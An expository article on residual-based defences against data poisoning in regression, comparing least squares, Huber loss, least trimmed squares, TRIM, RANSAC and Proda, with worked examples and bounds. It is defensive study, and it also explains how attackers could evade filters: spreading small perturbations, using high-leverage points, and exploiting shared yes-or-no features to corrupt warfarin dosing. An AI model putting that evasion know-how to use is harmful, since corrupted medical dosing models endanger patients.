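# Using residuals to separate poisoned from clean training points in robust regression, and when this fails

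## What is a residual, and why might it expose a poisoned point?

Regression predicts a number from other facts about a case, such as the price of a house from its size, or the right dose of a drug from a patient's age and weight. The model learns from past cases, and some of those may be wrong, either by accident or because someone corrupted them deliberately, which is called data poisoning. A training point's residual is the gap between its actual value and the model's prediction. A common defence fits a model to the data, then removes the points with the largest residuals or gives them less weight. This can remove nearly all the poisoned points, but it can also remove clean ones instead.

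### Least squares and what it leaves over

Take house prices. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, worked with a public dataset of 1,460 houses. The features include floor area, number of rooms and location, and the recorded value is the sale price. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

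For house i, with features xᵢ and recorded price yᵢ, the residual is

rᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ)

If the model predicts $300,000 for a house that sold for $320,000, the residual is +$20,000. If the house had sold for $240,000, the residual would be −$60,000.

Least squares, the standard way to fit such a model, chooses the weights and the constant that minimize the sum of the squared residuals. Dividing that sum by the number of points gives the mean squared error, which is also the usual measure of how well a model predicts fresh data. Because the residuals are squared, the −$60,000 residual contributes nine times as much to the sum as the $20,000 one, so a badly wrong record can pull the whole fit towards itself. Leroy and Rousseeuw explain in *A New Algorithm for Resistant Regression* that a single bad point can move a least-squares estimate arbitrarily far.

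### Who could poison a regression

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. Most research on it concerns classification, where a model picks a category. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) still describes regression as less studied.

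The blood thinner warfarin shows why prediction errors matter. Too much causes bleeding, too little lets clots form, and the right dose differs a good deal between patients. *Estimation of the warfarin dose with clinical and pharmacogenetic data* (2009) presented a dose formula built on the records of 4,043 patients and checked on another 1,009. A prediction counted as successful if it fell within 20% of the dose on which the patient had stabilised.

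An international consortium of research centres assembled the Warfarin data. It had 59 contributors, who each supplied about 1.7% of the data on average, according to Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*. In the version that Jagielski and colleagues describe, which has 5,700 patients, that is just under a hundred records each. In Müller and colleagues' tests, poisoning 2% of the data was enough to do real harm, so one dishonest contributor of roughly average size could do it without access to the other 58 contributors' records. They suggest that the attacker in this hypothetical scenario could be a malicious doctor or nurse, a company trying to damage a rival's reputation, or a speculator betting against a share price.

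A threat model states what the attacker can change, knows and wants. Under response-only corruption, the attacker can falsify only the recorded values, which in the Warfarin data would mean real patients with false doses. Full corruption also lets the attacker falsify the features, and so invent patients with any ages and genes. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) treats these as two formally different problems. In its response-only version, the false values may still depend on each point's true features, so an attacker can falsify doses for some kinds of patient and not others. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues list a third possibility, in which the attacker alters features and leaves the recorded values alone.

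Papers usually limit the number of poisoned points and confine their values to a plausible range. Jagielski and colleagues rescale every feature and every recorded value to lie between 0 and 1 and let the attacker choose any values in that range. They consider one attacker who knows the training data and the learning algorithm, and another who knows the algorithm but has only similar data collected elsewhere.

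Attackers' goals divide mainly into general error and specific errors. An attacker who wants general error tries to make the model bad for everyone, so that doctors can no longer use it. One who wants specific errors might aim for overdoses in patients with one genetic variant and sensible doses for the rest, which would be much harder to notice. Jagielski et al. and Carnerero-Cano et al. both concentrate on general error.

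The last thing to pin down is how much of the data the attacker controls. With n clean points and p poisons, the poison share is

ε = p / (n + p)

Some work uses the ratio of poisons to clean points instead, α = p/n, and the two are easy to confuse. The conversion is ε = α/(1 + α). An α of 0.25 is a poison share of 20%, and an α of 1 is a share of 50%. (Jagielski and colleagues give this formula correctly, but a misprint beside it puts the number of clean points over the total where the number of poisons belongs.)

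Researchers disagree about how large a poisoned share is realistic. Jagielski and colleagues note that earlier work rarely went above 20%, on the grounds that an attacker can control only a small fraction of the participants in, for example, a crowdsourcing project. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues think larger shares are plausible when the data come from sensors, because a few suppliers make most of the devices, many devices have the same weakness, and compromising each additional one takes the attacker almost no extra effort. The defender generally does not know ε, which, as Müller and colleagues stress, may well be zero.

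### The argument for looking at residuals

Methods that clean training data before use rest, in the words of NIST, on the insight that poisoned samples "are typically different" from regular ones. For regression one can spell that out as an argument with four premises:

1. A poison must disagree with the clean relationship between features and recorded values in order to do harm.
2. That disagreement shows as a residual.
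3. Clean points have smaller residuals.
4. The reference fit, meaning the fitted model against which the defender measures residuals, is close enough to the truth to show the difference.

If all four premises hold, nearly all the poisoned points have residuals above some cutoff and nearly all the clean points have residuals below it. We call this separation. Jagielski and colleagues observe that a defender who knew the true parameters could keep the points with the lowest residuals. But nobody knows the true parameters, and each premise can fail.

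The safest of these assumptions is that poisoned points must lie off the clean fit to do harm, and for plain least squares one can prove this. At the least-squares fit, the products of each point's residual and its features sum to zero. A new point exactly on the clean fit has a residual of zero, so it adds nothing to the sum and the fit stays where it was. A poisoned point off the fit adds its residual times its features, and the fit has to move to bring the sum back to zero. These contributions add up, so poisoned points need not lie far off the fit to do harm together. A hundred slightly wrong doses can shift the fit as much as a handful of absurd ones, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that attackers will often prefer to use more points with smaller changes.

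Whether a poisoned point's disagreement with the clean data shows up as a residual depends on how tightly the clean data constrain the prediction at that point. They constrain it tightly among ordinary patients, but for a patient unlike any other in the dataset, there is little other data nearby, so the poisoned point may largely determine its own fitted value. Statisticians call this pull leverage, and it can leave a badly wrong point with a very small residual.

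Clean points can also have large residuals. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, warn that outliers are not necessarily errors and may belong to a different population or reflect unusual circumstances. For example, the better of the two formulas in *Estimation of the warfarin dose with clinical and pharmacogenetic data*, which used genetic information, succeeded for only 24.8% of the patients who needed at least 49 mg a week. The records for the other three quarters were presumably clean, but a residual-based filter might have flagged them.

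The premise about the reference fit is nearly circular, because the defender needs a good fit to find the poisoned points but has to remove those points to get one. Rousseeuw and Hubert describe how outliers can distort an ordinary fit so badly that they no longer stand out from it, which is called masking. They avoid this by first finding a fit that suits the majority of the data, then flagging the points that deviate from it.

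### The simplest case

A stripped-down example shows how far the argument can go. Suppose there are no features. Every clean value is 0, a share ε of the points are poisons, all of them at some value δ above 0, and the fitted model is the mean of everything, which is the least-squares answer when there is nothing to predict from. The mean is then εδ. Each poison has a residual of δ − εδ, or (1 − ε)δ. Each clean point has a residual of −εδ, whose size is εδ. The poisons have the larger residuals as long as 1 − ε is greater than ε, that is, as long as ε is below one half. With δ set at 10:

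| Poison share ε | Fitted mean | Size of poison residuals | Size of clean residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 40% | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 60% | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The comparison does not depend on the distance δ. Poisons further away shift the mean more, but they increase both sets of residuals in the same proportion. The ranking of the residuals can also be correct when the reference fit is bad. At a poison share of 40%, the mean has moved almost halfway to the poisons, yet the poisons still have the larger residuals.

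Rousseeuw and Hubert give an example in which five measurements of a length are 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28, but the fourth is recorded as 63.1. The mean rises from 6.29 to 17.65. The false value then has a residual of about 45.5, and the other four have residuals of about −11.4. The ratio in size is four to one, as a poison share of one fifth implies. Ranking the points by residual size therefore identifies the false value.

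But a defender who follows a common rule of thumb and flags points more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean will find nothing. The false value scores only 1.79, because it has inflated the standard deviation as well. A lower cutoff would separate the points. The same problem occurs in large datasets. In the example with values at 0 and δ, a poison's score in a large dataset is the square root of (1 − ε)/ε, which falls below 2.5 once ε passes about 14%, no matter how far away the poisons are.

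The limit of one half applies to every method, not just those based on means. Leroy and Rousseeuw explain that when more than 50% of the data is bad, one cannot tell the good observations from the bad. For example, if 60% of the points sit at 10 and 40% at 0, no calculation on those numbers can show which group is clean. Diakonikolas and colleagues state the same condition for regression under full corruption, where a bounded error requires ε below one half.

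In practice the limit is lower. One reason is noise. Let the clean values scatter around 0 with standard deviation σ, so that nearly all of them lie within 3σ. The clean points on the side away from the poisons now have residuals of up to εδ + 3σ in size, and separation requires (1 − ε)δ to exceed that. Rearranged, the condition is

ε < 1/2 − 3σ/(2δ)

When poisoned points lie at a distance of ten σ, separation fails once they make up 35% of the training data. At five σ it fails at 20%, and at three σ it fails at any share, however small. Points that close are harder to detect, but each one also does less damage.

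The other reason is that a point's features can affect how hard it pulls on the fit. When the fit is a mean, every point pulls equally, so poisons that make up a tenth of the data account for a tenth of the pull. In a regression, poisons at unusual feature values can pull on the fit at their own position much harder than their share of the data would suggest. Their residuals can then be smaller than those of the clean points, even when poisons make up well under half of the data.

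### Catching the poisons or getting a good model

A defender may want to identify the poisoned points or may only want an accurate model, and a filter can achieve one without the other. A consortium that suspects one of its 59 contributors needs to identify the poisoned points, while a hospital that just wants sensible doses can tolerate a few false records if they do no harm. Detection also matters to the attacker because, as Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out, a defender who detects the attack may discard the training set, undoing everything the attacker gained.

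Jagielski and colleagues designed their defence for a goal like the hospital's. Some attack points will survive the filter, but they accept this because the survivors have small residuals, lie close to legitimate points and so contribute little to the poisoning. The mean-only example supports this, at least when the share of poisons is small. If 5% of the points are poisons at a distance of one σ, their residuals won't expose them, but they move the mean by only 0.05σ. The filter catches none of the poisons, yet the model is still nearly perfect.

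A filter can also catch the poisons and still make the model worse. Suppose the poisons lie among the high-dose Warfarin patients, and the filter removes every record in that range with a large residual. It may well catch all the poisons, but it will also delete legitimate records from many patients who need a lot of the drug, and the refitted model may then predict too low a dose for people like them. More generally, Müller and colleagues point out that removing legitimate data can take out structure the model needs and raise its error on new cases. Like Jagielski and colleagues, they judge defences mainly by that error, which doesn't show how many of the poisons a filter removed.

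## How do defenders turn residuals into a filter?

A residual filter needs a reference fit and a rule for handling points with large residuals from that fit. The rule is usually simple. It is harder to get a reference fit that the poisoned points have not already distorted, and methods differ mainly in how they do this.

Six points are enough to show the differences. Five clean points lie exactly on the line y = x, at (0,0), (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) and (4,4), and an attacker adds one poison at (2,10). Least squares on all six points gives

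y = x + 4/3

The poisoned point has the average feature value, so it raises the fitted line without changing its slope. Each clean point now has a residual of −4/3. The poisoned point's residual is 10 − (2 + 4/3) = 20/3, five times as large in magnitude. If the defender drops the point with the largest residual and refits on the other five, this single trimming step restores the clean fit, y = x.

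The defender in this example knew to drop exactly one point. Real defenders have to decide how many points to distrust and how much to distrust each one.

### Flagging points beyond a cutoff

A defender who does not know the number of poisons can flag every point whose residual is large compared with the noise scale. With σ̂ as the estimate of that scale, the rule is to flag point i if

|rᵢ| / σ̂ > c

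Dividing by σ̂ standardises the residual, so the same cutoff c works for house prices in dollars and drug doses in milligrams. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008), a survey of robust statistics, sets c at about 2.24, the size that 2.5% of residuals exceed when the noise follows a normal distribution. *Sparse least trimmed squares regression for analyzing high-dimensional large data sets* (Alfons, Croux and Gelper, 2013) uses the same cutoff. At this cutoff, the filter will wrongly flag about 35 of 1,400 clean records with normal noise.

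The filter's result depends heavily on how σ̂ is estimated. In the six-point example, the poison inflates the ordinary standard deviation to 2.98. Its score is therefore only 2.236, so a filter with a cutoff of 2.241 misses it.

The remedy is to estimate the scale from the points that fit best. Sort the squared residuals from smallest to largest, write r²₍ᵢ₎ for the i-th smallest, and use only the first h of them:

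σ̂ = c_h · √( (1/h) · Σᵢ₌₁ʰ r²₍ᵢ₎ )

Leaving out the largest residuals makes the data look less noisy than they are, and the factor c_h corrects for this. When h is three quarters of the data and the noise is normal, c_h is about 1.65 by the formula in Alfons and colleagues. The residuals must come from a fit that resists outliers, or the h smallest may include those of poisoned points.

The fit used to compute the residuals can greatly change which points a filter flags. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* describes a regression of one brightness measure on eight other characteristics for 56,744 stars from a survey of the night sky. With residuals from ordinary least squares, most of the stars fell within the cutoff and the data seemed to follow one trend. With residuals from a robust fit and the same cutoff, a large group that least squares had masked stood out. These were giant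 stars, which behave differently from the rest, and their records were genuine.

### Huber's loss

A cutoff treats a residual just below it as harmless and one just above it as intolerable. The statistician Peter Huber proposed a gentler treatment in 1964. His loss function replaces the squared residual in the fit:

- ρ(r) = r²/2 when |r| ≤ k
- ρ(r) = k|r| − k²/2 when |r| > k

The slope of the loss at a point's residual r determines how strongly that point pulls on the fit. With squared loss, the pull grows without limit as |r| grows, while Huber's loss caps it at k once |r| reaches k. Fitting with Huber's loss amounts to weighted least squares, where a point has full weight while |r| is within k and weight k/|r| beyond that. Since the weights depend on the residuals and the residuals depend on the fit, the algorithm alternates between updating the weights and refitting until both settle.

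With k = 1, the fit to the six-point example converges to y = x + 1/5. The poison has a residual of 7.8, which gives it a weight of about 0.13. The error is less than a sixth of the least-squares error, and it would be no larger if the poison lay a thousand times further up, because the poison's influence has already reached its limit. But that influence adds up across poisons. If p poisons are stacked at that position against n clean points, each one raises the line by k/n, for a total of k·p/n, as long as there are fewer poisons than clean points.

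The defender must choose k, and a sensible choice depends on the noise scale, so the defender must again estimate that scale. When Jagielski and colleagues compared their own method with Huber's, they tried five settings between 1.1 and 2 for Huber's and kept the best.

Huber's loss caps the residual's contribution to a point's pull on the model, but the pull on each weight is this capped residual times the point's feature value. An attacker who can also choose the features can therefore make the pull as large as the permitted range of features allows. This is why *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* gives methods of Huber's type a breakdown point of zero. The breakdown point is the smallest share of corrupted points that can push an estimate arbitrarily far off, and for these methods a single point is enough, however large the dataset. Alfons and colleagues prove the same for a family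 of related methods, including minimising absolute residuals, even when a penalty on large weights is added. Huber's loss is thus better suited to response-only corruption than to full corruption.

### Least trimmed squares

Least trimmed squares, which Peter Rousseeuw proposed in 1984, gives the worst-fitting points no influence at all. For a chosen number h, it looks for the parameters θ (the weights and the constant) that minimise the sum of the h smallest squared residuals:

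minimise over θ: Σᵢ₌₁ʰ r²₍ᵢ₎(θ)

The method sorts the residuals again for every candidate θ, so different lines may leave out different points. Equivalently, it searches for the h points that a least-squares fit matches most closely. With h = 5, the six-point example has six possible subsets. The squared residuals sum to zero for the subset without the poison and to about 50 for each of the others.

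The usual choice for h is about three quarters of the data, which gives a breakdown point of about 25%. Setting h close to half the data raises the breakdown point to nearly 50%, but a small h makes the fit less precise because it ignores many good points. Statisticians recover most of that precision with a second stage. They compute standardised residuals for all the points using the trimmed fit as the reference, apply the cutoff of 2.24, and refit on every point that passes. The number of points removed in the end then depends on the data, so h only has to be a cautious first guess.

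Real datasets have too many subsets to check them all. A training set of 300 clean points and 75 poisons has around 10⁸⁰ subsets of size 300. Peter Rousseeuw and Katrien Van Driessen therefore built a fast approximate algorithm around the concentration step, or C-step. This step starts from any fit, selects the h points with the smallest residuals, and runs least squares on them.

The step can never make things worse, and the proof is short. Let Q(H, θ) be the sum of squared residuals over a set H of h points under parameters θ, and let the step lead from H₁ and θ₁ to H₂ and θ₂. Then

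Q(H₂, θ₂) ≤ Q(H₂, θ₁) ≤ Q(H₁, θ₁)

The right inequality holds because H₂ contains the points with the h smallest squared residuals under θ₁, so no other set of that size can have a smaller sum. The left inequality holds because θ₂ is the least-squares fit to H₂. There are only finitely many subsets, so repeating the step must eventually stop reducing the sum. It stops at a local minimum, where another step changes nothing, but a quite different subset may still have a much smaller sum.

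So the starting point matters a great deal. The fast algorithm randomly draws just enough points to determine a fit, then takes the h points closest to that fit as its first subset. A model with five features and a constant needs six points. If a fifth of the data are poisoned, six random points are all clean with probability 0.8⁶, or 26%, while a random subset of 300 points would almost never be all clean. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* reports that starting from these small groups gives much better initial fits than starting from random subsets of size h.

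The algorithm tries many such starts. A common version draws 500, runs two concentration steps from each, keeps the ten results with the smallest sums, and continues only those until they stop changing. The Python library robpy uses these numbers by default. With five features and a poison share of 20%, about 130 of the 500 starts would be clean. With 50 features, the chance of even one clean start falls below 1%. A start with a few poisoned points can still lead to the right answer, but it is not guaranteed to.

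Alfons and colleagues extended the method to data with very many features. One of their datasets had 59 observations and 22,283 features, where ordinary least trimmed squares cannot run at all because the features outnumber the points. They added the lasso penalty, which charges the model for the absolute size of its weights and sets many of them to exactly zero:

minimise over θ: Σᵢ₌₁ʰ r²₍ᵢ₎(θ) + hλ · Σⱼ |wⱼ|

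Here λ sets the strength of the lasso penalty. The concentration step still works when a lasso fit replaces least squares, and the two inequalities still hold. A lasso fit can also start from just three points, however many features there are. At a poison share of 20%, three random points are all clean about half the time, so the chance of a clean start no longer falls as the number of features grows. The fit from three points is very crude, so the concentration steps have to improve it more.

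Lasso users normally centre and rescale the features before fitting, using averages from the whole dataset, including the poisoned points. Alfons and colleagues instead recomputed these averages from each subset. *Fast algorithm for sparse least trimmed squares via trimmed-regularized reformulation* (2024) gives a faster algorithm for penalised trimming, and *Non-asymptotic analysis of the performance of the penalized least trimmed squares* (2025) adds new theory.

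### TRIM

TRIM is the defence that Jagielski and colleagues proposed in 2018 for poisoned regression. Suppose that the training set has N points, of which n are clean and p = N − n are poisons, and that the defender knows p. TRIM looks for the parameters θ and the retained set I of exactly n points that together give the smallest loss:

minimise over θ and I: L(I, θ) = (1/n) · Σ_{i∈I} (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λΩ(w), where |I| = n

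The term λΩ(w) is a penalty on large weights, which may be the lasso penalty, the squared penalty of ridge regression, a mixture of the two known as the elastic net, or nothing at all. Either one is easy to find given the other, so TRIM alternates between them:

1. Pick n of the N points at random and fit the model to them.
2. Compute the residuals of all N points under the current fit.
3. Keep the n points with the smallest squared residuals.
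4. Refit on those n points and record the loss.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss is the same as in the previous round.

In the six-point example n is 5, so the random start leaves out one point. If that is the poisoned point, the first fit is already y = x. If it is a clean point, the first fit is wrong, but the poisoned point still has the largest residual in all five cases, and the next round drops it. The loss then stays at zero and the loop ends.

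With no penalty and h set to n, TRIM has the same objective as least trimmed squares, and steps 2 to 4 are the concentration step. The proof that TRIM stops uses the same argument. Neither choosing the points nor refitting can raise the loss, and the number of subsets is finite. Jagielski and colleagues say that trimmed losses from robust statistics inspired them, but they cite no paper on least trimmed squares. They describe their main contribution as applying trimming to regularised regression (regression with a penalty on the weights) in an adversarial setting.

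Alfons and colleagues had published the lasso version of regularised trimming, including the concentration steps, five years before TRIM extended the idea to ridge regression and the elastic net. TRIM's larger advance was in handling adversarial data. Statisticians had mostly worried about accidents and unusual subpopulations, but Jagielski and colleagues tested trimming against points that an attacker had optimised to do harm. They also proved an error bound that requires no assumption about how the attacker chooses the poisoned points. The bound applies to the best possible solution of the minimisation, which the loop may not find.

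TRIM also left out two safeguards of the older algorithm. One is the search over many starts. The published loop starts once, from a random subset of size n, which is the kind of start that Rousseeuw and Van Driessen avoided. If 75 of 375 points are poisons, a random 300 will contain about 60 of them and rarely fewer than 50, so TRIM's first fit is about as poisoned as a fit to all the data. TRIM can still succeed, because a bad fit may rank the residuals correctly, and each round that removes some poisons makes the next ranking more reliable. But if the first ranking is badly wrong, TRIM has no other start to try.

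TRIM also lacks the safeguard of a second stage, in which a cutoff decides how many points to leave out. Instead, it always discards exactly p points. If a defender sets p to 75 when there are no poisoned points, TRIM discards 75 clean points. If the defender sets p to 20 when there are 75 poisoned points, at least 55 of them remain.

Using a single start makes the loop faster. Jagielski and colleagues could not rule out the loop passing through an enormous number of subsets, but in practice it needed a few dozen rounds at most. On their house-price data, it took an average of 0.02 seconds, compared with 0.33 for RANSAC and 7.86 for Huber's method.

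### RANSAC

Martin Fischler and Robert Bolles introduced RANSAC (random sample consensus) in computer vision in 1981. It starts with as few points as possible and looks for others that agree with them, whereas least squares starts with all the data.

The defender draws m random points, fits the model to them, and counts how many points in the whole dataset lie within a chosen tolerance of the fit. If the count is high enough, the defender accepts the fit, usually after refitting on all the points within the tolerance. Otherwise the defender draws again, up to a set number of times.

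Two points are enough to fit a line, and the six-point example contains 15 pairs. Ten pairs consist of two clean points and give the line y = x, which fits all five clean points. Four pairs join the poisoned point to a clean point, and each gives a steep line that passes through those two points but far from the others. The remaining pair, (2,2) and (2,10), is vertical and gives no usable line. A defender who requires at least four points to fit within a tolerance of, say, 0.5 will therefore accept only y = x.

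To find out how many draws to allow, *The RANSAC (Random Sample Consensus) Algorithm*, a University of Edinburgh note, works from the chance of repeated failure. If a random point is clean with probability 1 − ε, then m points are all clean with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, and L draws in a row all contain at least one poison with probability

(1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ)ᴸ

The defender picks an acceptable failure probability and solves for L, the number of draws. When fitting a line to data that is 20% poisoned, eight draws are enough to bring the failure probability below one in a thousand.

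RANSAC does not require the number of poisoned points as an input, but it does require two other cutoffs, a tolerance and a minimum number of agreeing points. If the tolerance is too wide, poisoned points count as agreeing. If it is too narrow, clean points with ordinary noise don't count, and even a good fit may not have enough agreeing points to be accepted.

RANSAC's results also depend on how many points it draws. Jagielski and colleagues tried five sizes, evenly spaced from 25 to the total number of clean points, and kept whichever gave the lowest error. At a poison share of 20%, a draw of 25 points is entirely clean about once in 265 attempts, and a draw of 100 about twice in ten billion. With several hundred clean points, all but the smallest of the five sizes are above 100, so RANSAC almost never worked from a clean sample. A slightly contaminated sample can still give a decent fit,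 and very few points are of little use for fitting a model with hundreds of features. But RANSAC's main advantage comes from fitting a small clean sample, and most of the sizes tested were too large to provide one.

### Proda

Proda, a probabilistic defence algorithm, improves on TRIM by using small random groups. *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposed it together with a new attack. The defender draws β random groups of γ points each and fits a model to every group. For each model, the defender finds the n points in the whole training set closest to it, refits on those points and records the mean squared error. The defender then keeps the set of n points with the lowest error.

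Proda closely resembles the fast algorithm for least trimmed squares. Each group supplies a starting fit, and the refit on the n nearest points is a single concentration step. Proda then picks the best candidate, whereas Rousseeuw and Van Driessen's algorithm takes a second step and continues with the ten best candidates.

The number of groups comes from the same calculation as in RANSAC. A group of γ points is entirely clean with probability (1 − ε)^γ, so the chance that none of the β groups is clean is (1 − (1 − ε)^γ)^β. Wen and colleagues require this to be below 10⁻⁵:

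(1 − (1 − ε)^γ)^β < 10⁻⁵

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

β > ln(10⁻⁵) / ln(1 − (1 − ε)^γ)

Wen and colleagues conclude that at least one group must be clean, and one almost certainly will be. But Proda chooses the group with the lowest error, which might be a contaminated one. They argue that any poisoned points in the chosen group must fit the pattern of the original data and so can do little harm. This is plausible when the clean data follow a tight pattern, as in the six-point example, but they do not prove it.

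They also claim that TRIM can take exponential time in the worst case, while Proda needs only logarithmic time. This is right in one respect. The formula contains a logarithm, so a defender only has to double the number of groups to cut the chance of failure from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰. The number of groups also doesn't depend on how many training points there are.

It depends very strongly on γ, however. When (1 − ε)^γ is small, the formula is close to

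β ≈ 11.5 / (1 − ε)^γ

At a poison share of 20%, every extra point in a group multiplies the number of groups by 1.25, and ten extra points multiply it by more than nine. That is exponential growth:

| Group size γ | Chance that a group is clean | Groups needed at ε = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 29 |
| 25 | 0.4% | about 3,000 |
| 50 | 1 in 70,000 | about 800,000 |
| 89 | 1 in 420 million | about 5 billion |
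| 276 | 1 in 6 × 10²⁶ | about 6 × 10²⁷ |

A defender cannot avoid this by keeping γ small, because Wen and colleagues require γ to be at least one more than the number of features. Their loan data have 89 features, so the smallest permitted group has 90 points and the number of groups rises to about 6 billion. Their house-price data have 275 features, which puts them in the last row of the table. The minimum is often too small. On three of their four datasets, Proda with small groups did worse than TRIM, and they suggest that its performance levels off only as γ approaches the square of the number of features. With eight features, that means about 18 million groups of 64 points.

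A model fit to barely enough noisy points predicts the rest of the data poorly, and a single concentration step may not fix it. This is probably why Proda uses larger groups than the older algorithm does. Smaller groups followed by more concentration steps would make better use of the same computation, at least when there are few features.

The experiments support this arithmetic. Wen and colleagues tested the defence on only the first five features of the house data, four of the loan data, three of the Warfarin data and eight of a bicycle-hire dataset, citing computational limitations. They calculated the times they list from the number of iterations rather than measuring them. For γ = 50 the listed time is 806.646 seconds, which is the number of groups divided by a thousand. They state an assumed speed of a thousand iterations per microsecond, but at that speed 806,646 iterations would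 take less than a millisecond. They seem to have used a thousand iterations per second instead.

The iteration counts are more informative than the seconds. TRIM's listed average of 0.021 seconds converts in the same way to 21 iterations, compared with more than 800,000 for Proda with groups of 50. Proda's advantage is that the defender knows the amount of work in advance, whereas the only proven limit on TRIM's iterations is the enormous number of possible subsets. Proda's workload is small for the bicycle data with all 15 features, where the smallest permitted groups would need only about 400 draws, but for the full house data it is far more than any computer could handle.

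## What do the theorems guarantee, and under what assumptions?

TRIM's two theorems hold however the attacker chooses the poisoned points, but they guarantee rather little about the fitted model. Other researchers have proved stronger results for nearly the same iterative algorithm, under stronger assumptions about the data and the attacker.

### TRIM's two theorems

The first theorem guarantees only that TRIM's loop eventually stops, and the loop can stop at a bad fit.

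The second theorem concerns the quality of the fit. With α = p/n as before, let θ* be the ordinary fit to the n clean points, and L* its training loss. Finally, let θ̂ be the fit that, together with some retained set of n points, achieves the smallest possible loss on the poisoned data. Jagielski and colleagues proved that if α is below 1, there are (1 − α)n clean points on which

MSE(θ̂) ≤ L* / (1 − α)

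The factor 1/(1 − α) is 1.25 at α = 0.2 (a poison share of 16.7%), 1.33 at a poison share of 20%, and 2 at a poison share of one third.

The proof takes three steps. I leave out the penalty on large weights here, since it only adds a term that cannot be negative.

1. The clean set has n points, so it is one of the retained sets that the minimisation may choose. The smallest possible loss is therefore no larger than L*, and the squared residuals of θ̂ on its retained set add up to at most nL*.
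2. That retained set also has n points. At most p of them are poisons, so at least n − p = (1 − α)n are clean.
3. Dropping points from a sum of squares cannot increase it. The squared residuals on those (1 − α)n clean points therefore add up to at most nL*, and dividing by (1 − α)n gives the result.

In the six-point example, five clean points lie on y = x, so L* is zero. The theorem then implies that the best trimmed fit passes through at least four of the clean points, so it must be y = x.

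With noisier data, up to αn clean points may drop out of the retained set, and the theorem doesn't bound the errors on those points. It also doesn't establish how many poisons are removed, since the proof works even if all p stay in. It doesn't show that θ̂ is close to θ*, and it covers only the global minimum, which TRIM's loop may miss.

With a penalty, L* includes the penalty term, which loosens the bound. Jagielski and colleagues know of no attack that exploits this.

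### From some of the clean points to all of them

Jagielski and colleagues nevertheless treat the theorem as a bound on the error over all the clean data. They argue that clean data come from one stable distribution, so when α is small, the error on (1 − α)n clean points must be close to the error on all n, "regardless of the choices" of model and subset. They conclude, informally, that poisoning at α = 0.2 can raise the error by a factor of at most 1.25.

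This would be reasonable for a random subset, but the clean points in the theorem are the ones that survived trimming because θ̂ fits them well. Even with no poisons and a perfect model, the 80% of points with the smallest residuals have a mean squared error of only 0.44σ² under normal noise, compared with σ² for all the points.

The gap can be much larger with poisons. Suppose a dataset has ten clean patients, and the only feature is whether a patient carries a rare genetic variant. The recorded value is the patient's dose minus the standard dose. The eight patients without the variant take exactly the standard dose, and the two carriers take 1 mg more and 1 mg less. The clean fit predicts the standard dose for everyone, and its loss is (1 + 1)/10 = 0.2.

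An attacker now adds two false carriers, both at 10 mg above the standard dose, so α is 0.2 and TRIM has to keep ten of the twelve records. Keeping the ten clean records gives a loss of 0.2. Keeping the eight ordinary patients and the two false carriers gives a loss of zero, because a model that adds 10 mg for carriers fits all ten exactly. The global minimum therefore includes both poisoned records and excludes both real carriers.

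The theorem still holds because the model fits the eight ordinary patients exactly. But over all ten clean patients, the mean squared error is (9² + 11²)/10 = 20.2, or 101 times the clean loss. If the false doses were 100 mg above the standard, the error would be about 10,000 times the clean loss.

The step from some clean points to all of them needs an extra assumption, which is that no small group of clean points carries all the information about one part of the model. To make this precise, add a constant 1 to each point's features and write xᵢ for the result. Suppose that for every set S of (1 − α)n clean points and every direction v of length 1,

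Σ_{i∈S} (xᵢ·v)² ≥ cn

for some positive number c. Without a penalty, a bound on the parameters follows quickly. On the surviving clean points, the squared residuals of θ̂ add up to at most nL*, and so do those of θ*. The two residuals of a point differ by xᵢ·(θ̂ − θ*), so by the triangle inequality the squares of these differences add up to at most 4nL*. Hence

‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ 2√(L*/c)

Since L* is approximately σ², the parameters are off by at most a multiple of σ. In the example with the rare variant, c is zero because the eight ordinary patients have identical features, so their data contain no information about carriers.

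### Breakdown points and the cost of an exact answer

The breakdown point, the classical measure of robustness, also guarantees less than it may seem to, because an estimate that has not broken down can still be badly wrong as long as its error is bounded. *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression* (Suggala, Bhatia and colleagues, 2019) uses a stricter version, defined as the largest share of corruption at which the method is still sure to have a small error, given enough data.

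Neither version can tolerate an attacker who sees the data and corrupts half of the recorded values. Bhatia, Jain and Kar point out in *Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding* (2015) that such an attacker can move those values onto a second linear relationship, which then fits the data as well as the true one.

The usual figures for the breakdown point of least trimmed squares also assume that the points are in general position. *A Fast Algorithm for Robust Regression with Penalised Trimmed Squares* (2009) defines this to mean that any two distinct minimal sets of points determine different fits. Yes-or-no features easily violate this assumption, because many records share the same values. In the example above, two poisoned records out of twelve could push the fit arbitrarily far off, even though trimming removed two records.

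Even where the exact fit is robust, finding it can be very expensive. *Computation of Least Trimmed Squares* (2026) describes two families of alternatives to trying every subset:

- Integer-programming solvers treat the choice of points as a set of yes-or-no decisions and try to rule out many combinations at once. In the worst case their work grows as 2ᴺ, where N is the total number of points. The bounds they use to rule out combinations are typically weak for this problem, so they have to examine a prohibitive number of cases.
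- Geometric methods exploit the fact that only some subsets can ever be the h best-fitting points for any model. They solve on the order of Nᵈ least-squares problems, where d is the number of features.

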